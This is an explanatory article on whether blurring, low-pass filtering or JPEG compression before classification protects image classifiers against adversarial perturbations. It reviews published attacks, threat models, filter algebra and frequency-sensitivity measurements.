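# Can filtering an image before classification defend against adversarial perturbations?

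## What adversarial perturbations are and why filtering them out seems plausible

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier err. People usually don't notice the change. One of the simplest proposed defences is to blur the image, compress it or strip out its fine detail before classifying it. This is a preprocessing defence, which is any transformation that a defender applies to an image before classification to undo an attack.

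Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, demonstrated the problem in deep networks and named the altered images "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would switch a correctly classified image to a class they chose, and got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The size of the change matters much less than its direction. When they added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced a network's accuracy to zero.

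### Budgets and gradients

An attacker with no limits could replace the whole image, so any test has to cap how much the attacker can change it. This cap, measured by a stated norm, is called the perturbation budget. Most papers use one of two norms.

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. Ordinary images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers give budgets as fractions of 255. Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel whose red value is 120 can take any value from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. Every other value in the image can move up or down by as much at the same time.

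The $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this norm restricts the total size of the perturbation but lets the attacker choose how to distribute the changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5 lets the attacker change all of them by about 1/255, or change two of them across the whole range and leave the rest alone.

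Neither norm is a very good measure of what people notice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) grant that such budgets match real threats poorly. They defend using the budgets because they are precise, and because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget.

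To find a good perturbation, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. A network learns by computing a loss, a number that is high when the label is wrong, and adjusting its weights in whatever direction lowers it. That direction comes from the gradient. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so that the loss goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

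$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Each pixel value goes up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear model to explain why such small steps do so much damage. If the model multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$ and adds the results, then shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With $n$ = 150,528, $m$ = 0.01 and $\epsilon$ = 8/255, the sum changes by about 47. If the signs are random instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.12 for weights of equal size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough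 for the same thing to happen. In their best-known example, they changed the label of a photograph of a panda with a step no larger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

FGSM is fast but crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its designers never meant it to find the smallest perturbation, and that taking several smaller steps works better. The standard multi-step version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

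$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The set $S$ contains all perturbations within the budget, and $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step overshoots. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, $\Pi$ clips each pixel value to within 8 of the original on the 0–255 scale. The attacker takes small steps, for example $\alpha = 2/255$, and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow curves in the loss that FGSM would miss. Mądry's group restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better.

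The same paper turned the attack into a method of protection. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, and it takes a lot of compute because every training step includes an attack.

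### Frequency, low-pass filters and JPEG

Any image equals a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and the discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each pattern the image contains. For pixel values $x_{\mathbf n}$ at positions $\mathbf n = (n_1, n_2)$ in an image of size $\mathbf N = (N_1, N_2)$, the coefficients are

$$X_{\mathbf k} = \sum_{\mathbf n} x_{\mathbf n}\, e^{-2\pi i \langle \mathbf k,\, \mathbf n/\mathbf N\rangle}$$

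The pair $\mathbf k$ counts how many cycles the wave completes along each side of the image. Low frequencies carry slow variations, such as a sky fading towards the horizon or the overall shape of a dog. High frequencies carry fine detail such as fur and film grain, and make edges sharp. The finest possible pattern alternates from one pixel to the next. The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) is similar but uses only cosines, so its coefficients are real numbers.

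A low-pass filter keeps an image's slow variations and removes or weakens its fine detail. The frequencies it lets through are its passband. The most direct way to build such a filter is with a mask, a function that suppresses the high frequencies. In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) transform each colour channel into frequency coefficients, multiply them by the mask, and transform the result back. In their experiments, a circle of radius 65 marked the passband.

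Gaussian blur also reduces fine detail, but without explicitly converting the image to frequencies. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights that follow a bell curve. In frequency terms, this multiplies each coefficient by a factor that falls smoothly towards zero as frequency rises, whereas a sharp-edged mask deletes the high-frequency coefficients. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of one pixel, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps about 95% of its strength, and one that alternates at every pixel keeps about 1%.

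Blurring is an example of convolution, an operation that neural networks also perform. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them at each position, and adds up the products to form a new map. The network learns these weights during training, whereas a blur's weights are chosen in advance. One grid may average nearby pixels much as a blur does, while another responds to edges at a particular angle. A typical layer has dozens of grids, and later layers apply the same operation to the maps that earlier ones produce.

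JPEG compression is a less obvious filter. The encoder works in five steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. It reduces the resolution of the colour channels.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the DCT to each block, which gives 64 coefficients per block.
4. It divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result to the nearest integer. This is quantisation.
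5. It packs the integers into a file without further loss.

JPEG discards fine colour detail in step 2. It discards most of the remaining fine detail in step 4, because the table typically has larger divisors for high frequencies. For example, dividing a low-frequency coefficient of 130 by 16 gives about 8.1. The encoder stores 8, and the decoder recovers 128, which is close to the original. Dividing a high-frequency coefficient of 12 by 50 gives 0.24, so the encoder stores zero and that texture is permanently lost. A lower quality setting means larger divisors and more zeros. Unlike a fixed mask, JPEG's effect on each coefficient depends on the coefficient's size, so a strong high-frequency pattern can survive where a faint one vanishes.

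### What the attacker knows

How well a filter performs depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. The least informed attacker has no access to the classifier, so they compute a perturbation on another model and hope it also fools the classifier. This is called a transfer attack, and it works more often than one might expect. In experiments on digits by Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations made for one network caused error rates of 2% to 87% in another, depending on the pair.

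An unaware attacker has the classifier, including its weights, and can compute its gradients, but does not know that images are filtered before classification. An attacker who also knows the filter can look for perturbations that survive it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

Shaham's group label these settings black-box, gray-box and white-box. These labels are common, but their meanings vary, so plain descriptions are safer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that researchers had used the same words with different meanings, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for a range of partial knowledge, including an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights.

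To choose among these settings, security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the adversary knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and an outsider cannot extract it by querying the system. A blur radius or a JPEG quality setting makes a poor key because it has perhaps a hundred plausible values, and an attacker can try them all. Carlini and colleagues accordingly treat success against an unaware attacker as a bare minimum that does not indicate how a defence will fare later. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, complain that many papers nonetheless claimed white-box security based on that test. They explain that Carlini had helped to define the unaware attacker in earlier work solely to show that some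 defences failed even against an opponent that weak.

### The case for filtering

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, write the defended system as $h(g(x))$, where $g$ transforms the image $x$ and $h$ classifies the result. The transformation is meant to remove the perturbation while leaving enough of the image for $h$ to recognise.

Filtering seems plausible as a defence because adversarial perturbations often look like fine static when magnified. FGSM moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so the perturbation is high-frequency wherever the sign flips between neighbouring pixels. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) identifies suppressing high-frequency content as the main reason that compression helps.

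People recognise blurred photographs without much trouble, and JPEG files look fine because human vision is less sensitive to the detail that the encoder discards. If a person can name an object from the low frequencies alone, those frequencies must contain the information needed to label it. A network trained on sharp images may not use that information as well. The low-pass filter that Shaham and colleagues tested cut one network's accuracy on unperturbed images from 95.6% to 85.5%.

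Filtering is also appealing because it takes little computation, works in front of any classifier, and leaves the weights unchanged. Someone who has downloaded a trained network can add a filter in an afternoon, whereas adversarial training requires retraining the network with several times the usual computation.

The idea is nearly as old as the problem. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, blurred adversarial digits before classification, found that many of them regained their correct labels, and inferred that adversarial noise sits mostly at high frequencies. The JPEG version, which later papers on compression usually cite as their starting point, dates from August 2016 and Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. (A preprint by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio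 had independently tried blur and JPEG that summer, among other transformations of adversarial images.)

Dziugaite and her co-authors had a more specific argument for JPEG compression than that noise is high-frequency. Nearly all the photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, are JPEG files. A network trained on them has therefore learned to behave sensibly on images that JPEG can produce, but training has put almost no constraint on what it does with other images. A perturbation almost certainly moves an image out of the set that JPEG can produce. Compressing the image again moves it back, and if the perturbation points mostly away from the set, this should remove most of it. Compression restored much of the lost accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but far less at 5/255 and 10/255. The researchers admitted that they did not understand why it worked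 at all, and called it "far from a solution".

Gu and Rigazio had already raised a deeper worry, that a filter followed by a classifier is just another classifier. An attacker who knows about the filter can backpropagate through it and search for perturbations that fool the combined system $h(g(x))$, just as they would attack the classifier alone. This leaves open whether filtering removes the weakness or stops only attacks designed without the filter in mind.

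## What the algebra of a filter predicts

In the defended system $f(g(x))$, the filter $g$ acts before the classifier $f$. The easiest filter to analyse is a low-pass filter with a sharp-edged mask. If $x$ is one long list of pixel values, this filter is a matrix $P$, and $g(x) = Px$. $P$ is an orthogonal projection, meaning that it is symmetric and that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The second application changes nothing because the first has already removed the high frequencies. Gaussian blur is also a matrix, but it weakens most frequencies without deleting them, so it isn't a projection. JPEG rounds its coefficients, so no matrix describes it exactly.

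### Perturbations inside the passband

Suppose an attacker has a perturbation $d$ and low-pass filters it before adding it to the image. Since $P^2 = P$,

$$P(x + Pd) = Px + P^2d = Px + Pd.$$

The classifier receives the filtered image plus the attacker's entire perturbation. A lower cut-off leaves the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, but any perturbation within the passband still reaches the classifier at full strength.

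The filter does shrink everything else. The removed part of a perturbation is perpendicular to the part that remains, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

$$\|d\|_2^2 = \|Pd\|_2^2 + \|d - Pd\|_2^2.$$

Projection therefore never increases a perturbation's $\ell_2$ size. A filter that keeps a quarter of the frequencies removes, on average, three quarters of the squared size of random noise, which halves its $\ell_2$ size, but an attacker has no reason to choose a perturbation at random.

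Filtering can still increase a perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ norm, because a sharp-edged mask produces ripples that can push individual pixels past the original budget. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) relates the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms through the largest $\ell_2$ norm that a perturbation can have after projection if it changed no pixel value by more than 1 beforehand. For a projection onto $r$ of $n$ dimensions, this number lies between $\sqrt r$ and $\sqrt n$, and a smaller value is better for the defender.

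An ordinary low-pass filter gets $\sqrt n$, the worst possible value, however narrow its passband, because a uniform change in brightness has frequency zero. Such a change can alter every pixel by the full budget and still pass through the filter untouched. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with a budget of 8/255, its $\ell_2$ size is about 12. Uniform brightening seldom changes a good classifier's prediction on a photograph, so a large perturbation that passes through the filter does not necessarily cause a misclassification. For their own certificates, Awasthi and colleagues limited the change to each DCT coefficient instead of each pixel, and they searched for projections built from sparse patterns to keep the value small.

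### The attacker's gradient

How much harm a perturbation does depends on the classifier's gradient. Let $L(z)$ be the loss when the classifier receives the image $z$. An attacker who knows the filter needs the gradient of $L(Px)$ with respect to $x$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\left[L(Px)\right] = P^\top(\nabla L)(Px) = P\,(\nabla L)(Px).$$

The attacker filters the image, computes the gradient at the filtered image as usual, and then filters the gradient. This adds one filtering operation per step, which takes almost no compute.

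Shaham and colleagues arrived at nearly the same formula by another route and called it the "filtered gradient attack". They write an image as a sum of basis patterns, such as waves, and put the patterns that the filter retains into the columns of a matrix $D_r$. The attacker may change only the coefficients of those patterns. The gradient with respect to the coefficients is $D_r^\top \nabla L(x)$, and multiplying by $D_r$ converts it back to pixels:

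$$D_r D_r^\top \nabla L(x) = P\,\nabla L(x).$$

The one difference is that Shaham's group take the gradient at the raw image $x$, whereas the exact chain rule requires it at $Px$. This doesn't matter for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere, but it can for a deep network. The group also ran a second attack that takes the gradient at the filtered image but omits the multiplication by $P$, so neither attack follows the exact gradient of a linear filter and its network. Their results against informed attackers may therefore somewhat overstate how well the low-pass filter protects the network.

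Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker's last step is to take the sign of each entry of the filtered gradient. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that this step puts some of the perturbation back outside the chosen band. The filter removes that part, but the attacker loses nothing, because the budget limits each pixel separately and changing some pixels less would not allow larger changes to others.

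### A classifier with four pixels

Take a classifier that multiplies four pixel values by the weights $w = (3, -1, 2, 0)$ and adds the results to get a score. The attacker may change each pixel by at most $e$. The most damaging choice moves each pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, $(e, -e, e, 0)$, and raises the score by $3e + e + 2e = 6e$. The fourth pixel has no weight, so the attacker leaves it alone. (Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.)

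A small blur placed before the classifier replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the next one, wrapping round at the end. The first filtered pixel is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and the fourth is $(x_4 + x_1)/2$. Each original pixel influences the score through two filtered pixels, so its effective weight is the average of their weights. For the first pixel this is $(3 + 0)/2 = 1.5$, and for the second it is $(-1 + 3)/2 = 1$. The four effective weights are $(1.5, 1, 0.5, 1)$.

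The old attack does poorly against these weights because it still lowers the second pixel, so it changes the score by only $1.5e - e + 0.5e = e$. An attacker who knows about the blur raises every pixel, because all the effective weights are positive, and this changes the score by $4e$.

| Perturbation | Score change without the filter | Score change with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| $(e, -e, e, 0)$, designed without the filter | $6e$ | $e$ |
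| $(e, e, e, e)$, designed for the filter | $4e$ | $4e$ |

The filter reduces the worst-case shift in the classifier's output from $6e$ to $4e$, or by one third. A researcher who tested only the old attack would report a sixfold reduction. The best attack on the filtered classifier brightens the image uniformly. The blur leaves this change intact, so the attack works equally well with or without the filter. An attacker who suspected a filter could use it and, if there were no filter, would do only a third less damage than the old attack.

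Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, give the general formulas. For weights $w$, a projection $P$ and a budget $\epsilon$, the score changes by

- $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ at worst, if there is no filter;
- $\epsilon\,|\mathrm{sgn}(w)^\top Pw|$, if there is a filter but the attacker designed the perturbation without it;
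- $\epsilon\|Pw\|_1$ at worst, if the attacker knows the filter.

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The defence they studied keeps the $K$ largest of each image's $N$ coefficients, but the formulas also hold for a fixed low-pass filter.

They then calculate the average effect when the weights are random. Against the unaware attacker, the change falls to about $K/N$ of its former size. Against the aware attacker, they prove a reduction nearly as good, but only if each basis pattern is localised (concentrated on a few pixels). Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, draw the practical lesson that keeping few patterns isn't enough, because the patterns must also be localised.

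The waves of a Fourier transform extend across the whole image, so a low-pass filter fails that condition. If the weights are independent draws from a bell curve, a typical entry of $Pw$ is $\sqrt{K/N}$ times the size of a typical entry of $w$, and the aware attacker's worst change shrinks in the same proportion. A filter that keeps 1% of the frequencies would then appear to reduce the change a hundredfold when tested against an unaware attacker, but would reduce an aware attacker's worst change only tenfold. Real classifiers don't have random weights, so these figures only illustrate the gap and don't predict its size.

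A sharp-edged mask can increase the worst change an attacker can cause. Suppose a four-pixel classifier has the weights $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and the mask deletes only the finest pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel. The effective weights become $(0.75, 0.25, -0.25, 0.25)$, and the worst change rises from $e$ to $1.5e$ because the attacker can now use pixels that previously had no influence. A plain blur cannot increase the worst change, because its weights are positive and add up to 1.

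### The same calculation for an $\ell_2$ budget

With an $\ell_2$ budget, the best attack points along the weight vector $w$, and the worst change is the budget times $\|w\|_2$. After projection it is the budget times $\|Pw\|_2$, which is never larger. The increase described above therefore cannot happen with an $\ell_2$ budget, but the reduction may be smaller than a frequency plot would suggest.

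Suppose the filter removes a band that contains 80% of the squared weight. The worst change is proportional to the length of the weight vector, so it falls only to $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ of its former value. To reduce it to a tenth, the filter would have to remove 99% of the squared weight.

### The margin can shrink too

A smaller score change helps only if the score has as far to go as before. The distance between an image's score and the threshold where the label changes is its margin. For a linear classifier, the smallest successful perturbation has the size

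$$\text{robust radius} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{worst score change per unit of budget}}.$$

The denominator is the dual norm of the weights (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*), which is $\|w\|_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ budget and $\|w\|_2$ for an $\ell_2$ budget. Filtering also changes the numerator, because the classifier now scores $Px$ instead of $x$.

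The earlier example used the weights $(3, -1, 2, 0)$ and a two-pixel blur. Here the label changes when the score drops below 1.8. A uniformly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, scores 2.0, and a faintly striped one, $(0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4)$, scores 2.6. The blur leaves the grey image unchanged and turns the striped image into the same grey, so both then score 2.0. The robust radius of the grey image rises from $0.2/6 \approx 0.033$ to $0.2/4 = 0.05$. The robust radius of the striped image falls from $0.8/6 \approx 0.133$ to 0.05, because the blur removes the stripes that had raised its score.

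The same thing can happen in the $\ell_2$ example. If filtering leaves the margin unchanged, the radius grows by a factor of about 2.2. If the margin falls to 45% of its original value, the radius stays the same, and below that the filter makes the image easier to attack. Some margins fall below zero, and the classifier then gets the image wrong even without an attack. This is presumably why the low-pass filter of Shaham and colleagues lowered accuracy on clean images by ten points.

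### Deep networks and retraining

Near any one image, a deep network often behaves as if it had a single weight vector. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues treat these units as switches. If no switch changes position, the network is linear, with an equivalent weight vector that depends on the image.

This makes the linear formulas reasonably accurate for very small perturbations. But filtering the image can flip switches, so the relevant weights are those at $Px$, which may differ from those at $x$. Larger perturbations also flip more switches. The algebra of $P$ does not determine how much of a given network's sensitivity lies in the passband, so that must be measured.

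Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, analyse curved decision boundaries with an idealised filter that leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks any deviation from them. The filter works well if the misclassified region lies near the edge of the perturbation budget, but fails if even a thin part of that region comes close to the image, since a shrunken perturbation can still land in it. They also trained networks on small photographs passed through a bilateral filter, a blur that preserves edges. Accuracy rose from 1.3% to 11.9% under an $\ell_2$ attack, but only from 0.2% to 1.0% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of about 8/255. The bilateral filter isn't linear, so these results don't test the formulas above, but they are the kind one would expect if the boundary lies close to most images.

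A linear classifier retrained on filtered images, by gradient descent from zero weights, ends up with all its weight in the passband. This is because every update is a combination of filtered images, which have no component outside the passband. For this classifier $Pw = w$, so the filter removes none of its weight, and any gain must come from better weights found during training.

Filtering an image before classification might defend against adversarial perturbations. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) argue that a linear transformation can help even if the model's first layer could learn it, as a convolutional layer could learn a blur, because ordinary training doesn't aim at robustness and so doesn't choose such a transformation by itself. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training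 penalises large weights, they show that applying an invertible transformation is equivalent to changing the penalty. If a Gaussian blur reduces a pattern to 1% of its strength, the penalty for putting weight on that pattern becomes ten thousand times larger, so training avoids it.

A linear filter followed by a linear classifier is still a linear classifier, so it cannot be more robust than the most robust linear classifier for the same training images. Faghri and colleagues show that, when a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent already converges to the most robust one under an $\ell_2$ budget. Filtering and retraining then cannot improve the radius of the most vulnerable training image. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, coordinate descent reaches the optimum instead, so a filter could still help a classifier trained by gradient descent. They also find that a two-layer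 convolutional network with no non-linear units converges to different weights, although it too can compute only linear functions. So even in the linear case, the architecture and the training algorithm affect how much weight the classifier gives each frequency.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested retraining in deep networks using a low-pass filtered version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on the original images labelled only 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly, while the same architecture trained on filtered images reached 88.51%. The retrained network was also nearly insensitive to high frequencies, but this adds little to a defence that already filters them out. A larger margin within the frequencies the filter keeps would help,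 but deleting the high frequencies gives no obvious reason to expect one.

The newer evidence is mixed. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that a network was more robust when its training images had informative content only at low frequencies, but the test used random noise, whose effects mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes add up. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested networks with PGD attacks and found no advantage from mixing filtered images into the training set. A more precise method, which scrambled the information outside a chosen low-frequency band, greatly changed which frequencies the networks relied on but improved robustness only modestly. I would put more weight on the PGD result, although the networks in that study had no filter in front of them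 at test time.

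## Measurements of which frequencies classifiers and perturbations use

To measure how much of a network's sensitivity lies in the frequencies a filter lets through, researchers have added single waves to images, filtered the images that networks train on, confined attacks to chosen frequencies, and measured how strong each frequency is in finished perturbations. Filtering looks promising if perturbations are mostly high-frequency and a classifier can do without high frequencies.

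### The Fourier heat map

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, mapped a network's sensitivity one frequency at a time. For each frequency $(i,j)$ they took four steps:

1. They generated a pattern of stripes, $U_{i,j}$, that contains only this frequency and has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.
2. They multiplied the stripes by a chosen size $v$ and a random sign $r$ (plus or minus one), and added them to an image $X$, treating each colour channel separately: $\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$.
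3. They did the same to many images, classified them all, and recorded the error rate.
4. They coloured the point $(i,j)$ on a map according to that error rate, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a normally trained network made many errors at every frequency except the lowest. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. Adding random noise to the training images had the same effect. With noise confined to a 3 by 3 square at the centre of the spectrum, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained and noise-trained networks.

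These waves are large by the standards of adversarial attacks. The group used $v = 4$ for CIFAR-10, a typical change of about 32/255 per pixel value, and $v = 15.7$ for ImageNet, or about 18/255. However, the group did not choose the waves to fool the network, whereas an attacker can combine many frequencies and decide where the crests of each wave fall. If random stripes at some frequency cause errors, an attacker can very probably use that frequency too. An attacker may also be able to use frequencies where the map shows few errors.

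### What it costs to remove high frequencies

Yin's group also trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered images. With only the lowest frequencies left, the photographs became blobs of colour, but the network still picked the right label from 1,000 options for more than 30% of them. With only high frequencies left, accuracy reached 50%, although the images looked almost blank to a person until the researchers rescaled the pixel values. Both ends of the spectrum therefore carry information about the label, and ordinary training does not penalize a network for using either.

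Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give some striking examples from CIFAR-10. They split eight test images into a low-frequency part, which looked nearly identical to the original, and a high-frequency part that people could barely see. The network labelled the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part wrongly. They picked these images to make the point, though, and on average the low frequencies are worth far more. A network trained only on low-frequency parts labelled 75% of ordinary test images correctly, and one trained only on the matching high-frequency parts got 10%, which is chance level. (Yin's high-frequency networks probably did better because the group tested them on the same kind of filtered image that they had trained on.)

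They also infer that if deleting an image's high frequencies changes the network's label, an attacker whose budget covers the deletion can use it as an attack. A network that depends more on faint detail is vulnerable to this attack on more images.

A defender would choose a milder filter. Yin's group trained networks with a low-pass filter permanently in front of them. The filter kept a 15 by 15 square of the 32 by 32 spectrum on CIFAR-10, or 22% of the frequencies, and 45 by 45 out of 224 by 224 on ImageNet, or 4%. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first for unaltered images and then for images with common kinds of damage.

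| Test images | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 76.2 | 70.8 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 90.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 41.9 | 60.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 42.9 | 48.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 57.2 | 40.3 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 44.5 | 34.7 |

Removing the high frequencies lowers accuracy on clean images by four to five points. Blur destroys high frequencies, so a network that never used them loses little accuracy on blurred images. Fog and low contrast mainly alter low frequencies, which are all the filtered network can use. The filter would therefore make a camera's classifier less accurate in fog, whether or not it defended against attacks.

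Those figures are for networks trained with the filter in place. Putting a filter in front of an already trained network is much easier, but it lowers accuracy much more. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 test images to a 16 by 16 square of the spectrum in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 46.7%, while a network trained on such images reached 91.5%. The loss can be smaller on large photographs. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that accuracy on 25 ImageNet classes fell from 84.6% to 77.2% with a circular passband of radius 37, and to 54.2% with a radius of 20.

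### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

The clearest statement that they are comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*. They attacked a network on 200 CIFAR-10 images with four methods, including FGSM and PGD, and compared the cosine coefficients of each image before and after. All four attacks appeared to change mostly the middle and high frequencies. Their measure was the relative change,

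$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{DCT}(x') - \mathrm{DCT}(x)}{\mathrm{DCT}(x)}\right|,$$

averaged over the images. Natural images have large coefficients at low frequencies and tiny ones at high frequencies, so the denominator does much of the work. If an image has a coefficient of 100 at a low frequency and 1 at a high frequency, and an attack adds 1 to both, the relative changes are 1% and 100%. A perturbation with equal strength everywhere would look strongly high-frequency on this measure.

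They also argue on theoretical grounds that an attacker should prefer high frequencies. The sum of the absolute pixel changes must be at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency coefficient, so altering that coefficient forces visible changes. This inequality is correct, but the same bound holds at every frequency, not just low ones. Each Fourier coefficient is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of magnitude 1, so the bound follows from the triangle inequality.

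Yin's group computed spectra without dividing by the image. For an ordinary network, the PGD perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. The group also describes these perturbations as having higher concentrations at high frequencies. That comparison is with natural images, which are concentrated at low frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, with a spectrum much like that of a natural image.

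Reducing a two-dimensional spectrum to a curve can mislead in a similar way. Some researchers add up the power in rings around the centre, and outer rings contain more coefficients than inner ones. Shao and colleagues use such sums for perturbations of 224 by 224 images, and they report low power at the lowest frequencies, rising towards the high ones. But a perfectly even spectrum would put 75% of its power between 56 and 112 cycles per image, because 75% of the coefficients within a radius of 112 lie there. The rise alone is therefore weak evidence that the perturbations favour high frequencies, and differences between networks measured in the same way are more informative.

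A low-pass filter looks effective against an attack computed without it even when the perturbation is spread evenly across frequencies. Yin's ImageNet filter would remove 96% of the squared $\ell_2$ norm of such a perturbation, leaving a fifth of the norm. The group still did not expect filtering to survive a worst-case attack, because their heat map shows that the ordinary network makes errors on random waves at nearly all frequencies, including many that a low-pass filter lets through. An attacker who searches among those frequencies should therefore find errors easily. The group says this applies to JPEG compression and any other method that relies on removing high-frequency content.

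This was a prediction, since Yin's group did not run an attack through a filter. Their heat map is also for a network trained on unfiltered images, and training with the filter in place could in principle make the network less sensitive to the frequencies the filter lets through.

### Attacks confined to a band

Maiya and colleagues tested the premise more directly, by forcing attacks into chosen frequencies. At each step of PGD they transformed the gradient into cosine coefficients, set those outside the band to zero, and transformed the result back before taking the step. The band that did the most damage was the one the network was most vulnerable in. (The sign step makes the separation imperfect under an $\ell_\infty$ budget.)

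The most effective attack frequencies depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against ordinary networks, and low-frequency attacks worked best against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of it, low- to middle-frequency attacks worked best against both kinds of network, though adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum.

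Maiya's group tested whether image resolution explains the difference between the datasets. A 32-pixel image cannot hold more than 16 cycles across its width, and in a 224-pixel photograph 16 cycles is a low frequency, so "high" on CIFAR-10 and "low to middle" on ImageNet might be the same features of the same objects at different resolutions. The group shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, retrained on them, and reported that the difference remained. It also remained with a second convolutional architecture and with an $\ell_2$ attack.

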